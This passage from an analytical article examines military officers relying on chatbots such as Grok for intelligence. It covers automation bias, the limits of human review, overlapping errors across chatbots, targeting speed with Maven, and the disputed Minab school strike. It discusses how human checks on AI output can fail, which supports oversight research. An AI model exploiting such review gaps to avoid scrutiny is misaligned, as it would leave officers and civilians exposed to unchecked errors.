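That would be a problem for anyone asking Grok about an unfolding event. The participants saw the aircraft and formed an opinion before they heard the advice. An officer who asks what caused an explosion at Port Selka usually has no opinion yet, and may never see the posts. Neither experiment used a language model, and Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. Officers could accept a chatbot's false claims much more than 14% of the time.

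Better models may not prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who keeps getting good answers from Grok may stop checking them.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Training that only taught staff to distrust AI could lead to similar mistakes.

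### Can reviewers catch the mistakes?

Heidy Khlaaf thinks human review offers much less protection than the military assumes. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said there was little reason to think that people double-checking an AI's work could catch every mistake, and that having a "human-in-the-loop", a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it, is "not always a meaningful mitigation". Khlaaf was worried about the volume of data behind some conclusions. Khlaaf was also worried about sentiment analysis, which tries to measure whether coverage is friendly or hostile, because even people struggle to judge this.

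Khlaaf is surely right that reviewers will miss some errors, but people also miss errors in reports written by other people. The military only needs to catch the errors that would change a decision, and a trained analyst who graded the missile claim at Port Selka would probably have caught that error.

This reply holds only if a trained analyst sees the claim. The Marines' rule makes each user responsible for checking but doesn't give them an analyst's skills or time. The supply officer could obey the rule by reading the two posts carefully and still be wrong.

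Comparing chatbots is another possible safeguard, and an easy one now that users can choose among three (SecureWorld, 2026), but the chatbots' errors overlap. If the errors were independent, two chatbots that each repeated one false post in 20 would both repeat the same one only once in 400. In Full Fact's list of 33 errors recorded before its own articles appeared, however, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT 5 together account for 43 mistakes, so at least five of the claims produced errors from more than one company's chatbot.

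The officer knows to look further when two chatbots give different answers, but when the answers match, calling the port provides better evidence than asking a third chatbot.

### Speed and the Minab school strike

All of these checks take time, and the Pentagon is trying to make decisions faster. Stanley told the House subcommittee that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days with Maven's help, according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. At that pace, even a ten-minute check of each target needs several teams working at once. Stanley did not say how many people reviewed each target or for how long. Maven is separate from GenAI.mil, and its operators have far better intelligence than posts on X.

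The cause of the strike on the girls' school in Minab, which killed about 120 children on the first day of that war, is disputed. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir, which makes Maven's software, said there was no evidence the software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

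Neither Grok nor X is known to have played any part in choosing the target. The Next Web reported in June that Maven was said to be running Anthropic's Claude at the time, and that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

If old intelligence was the cause, someone relied on an outdated record, which is a very different error from trusting a false post a few minutes old. Newer information, perhaps even a resident's post, might have shown that the building was a school.
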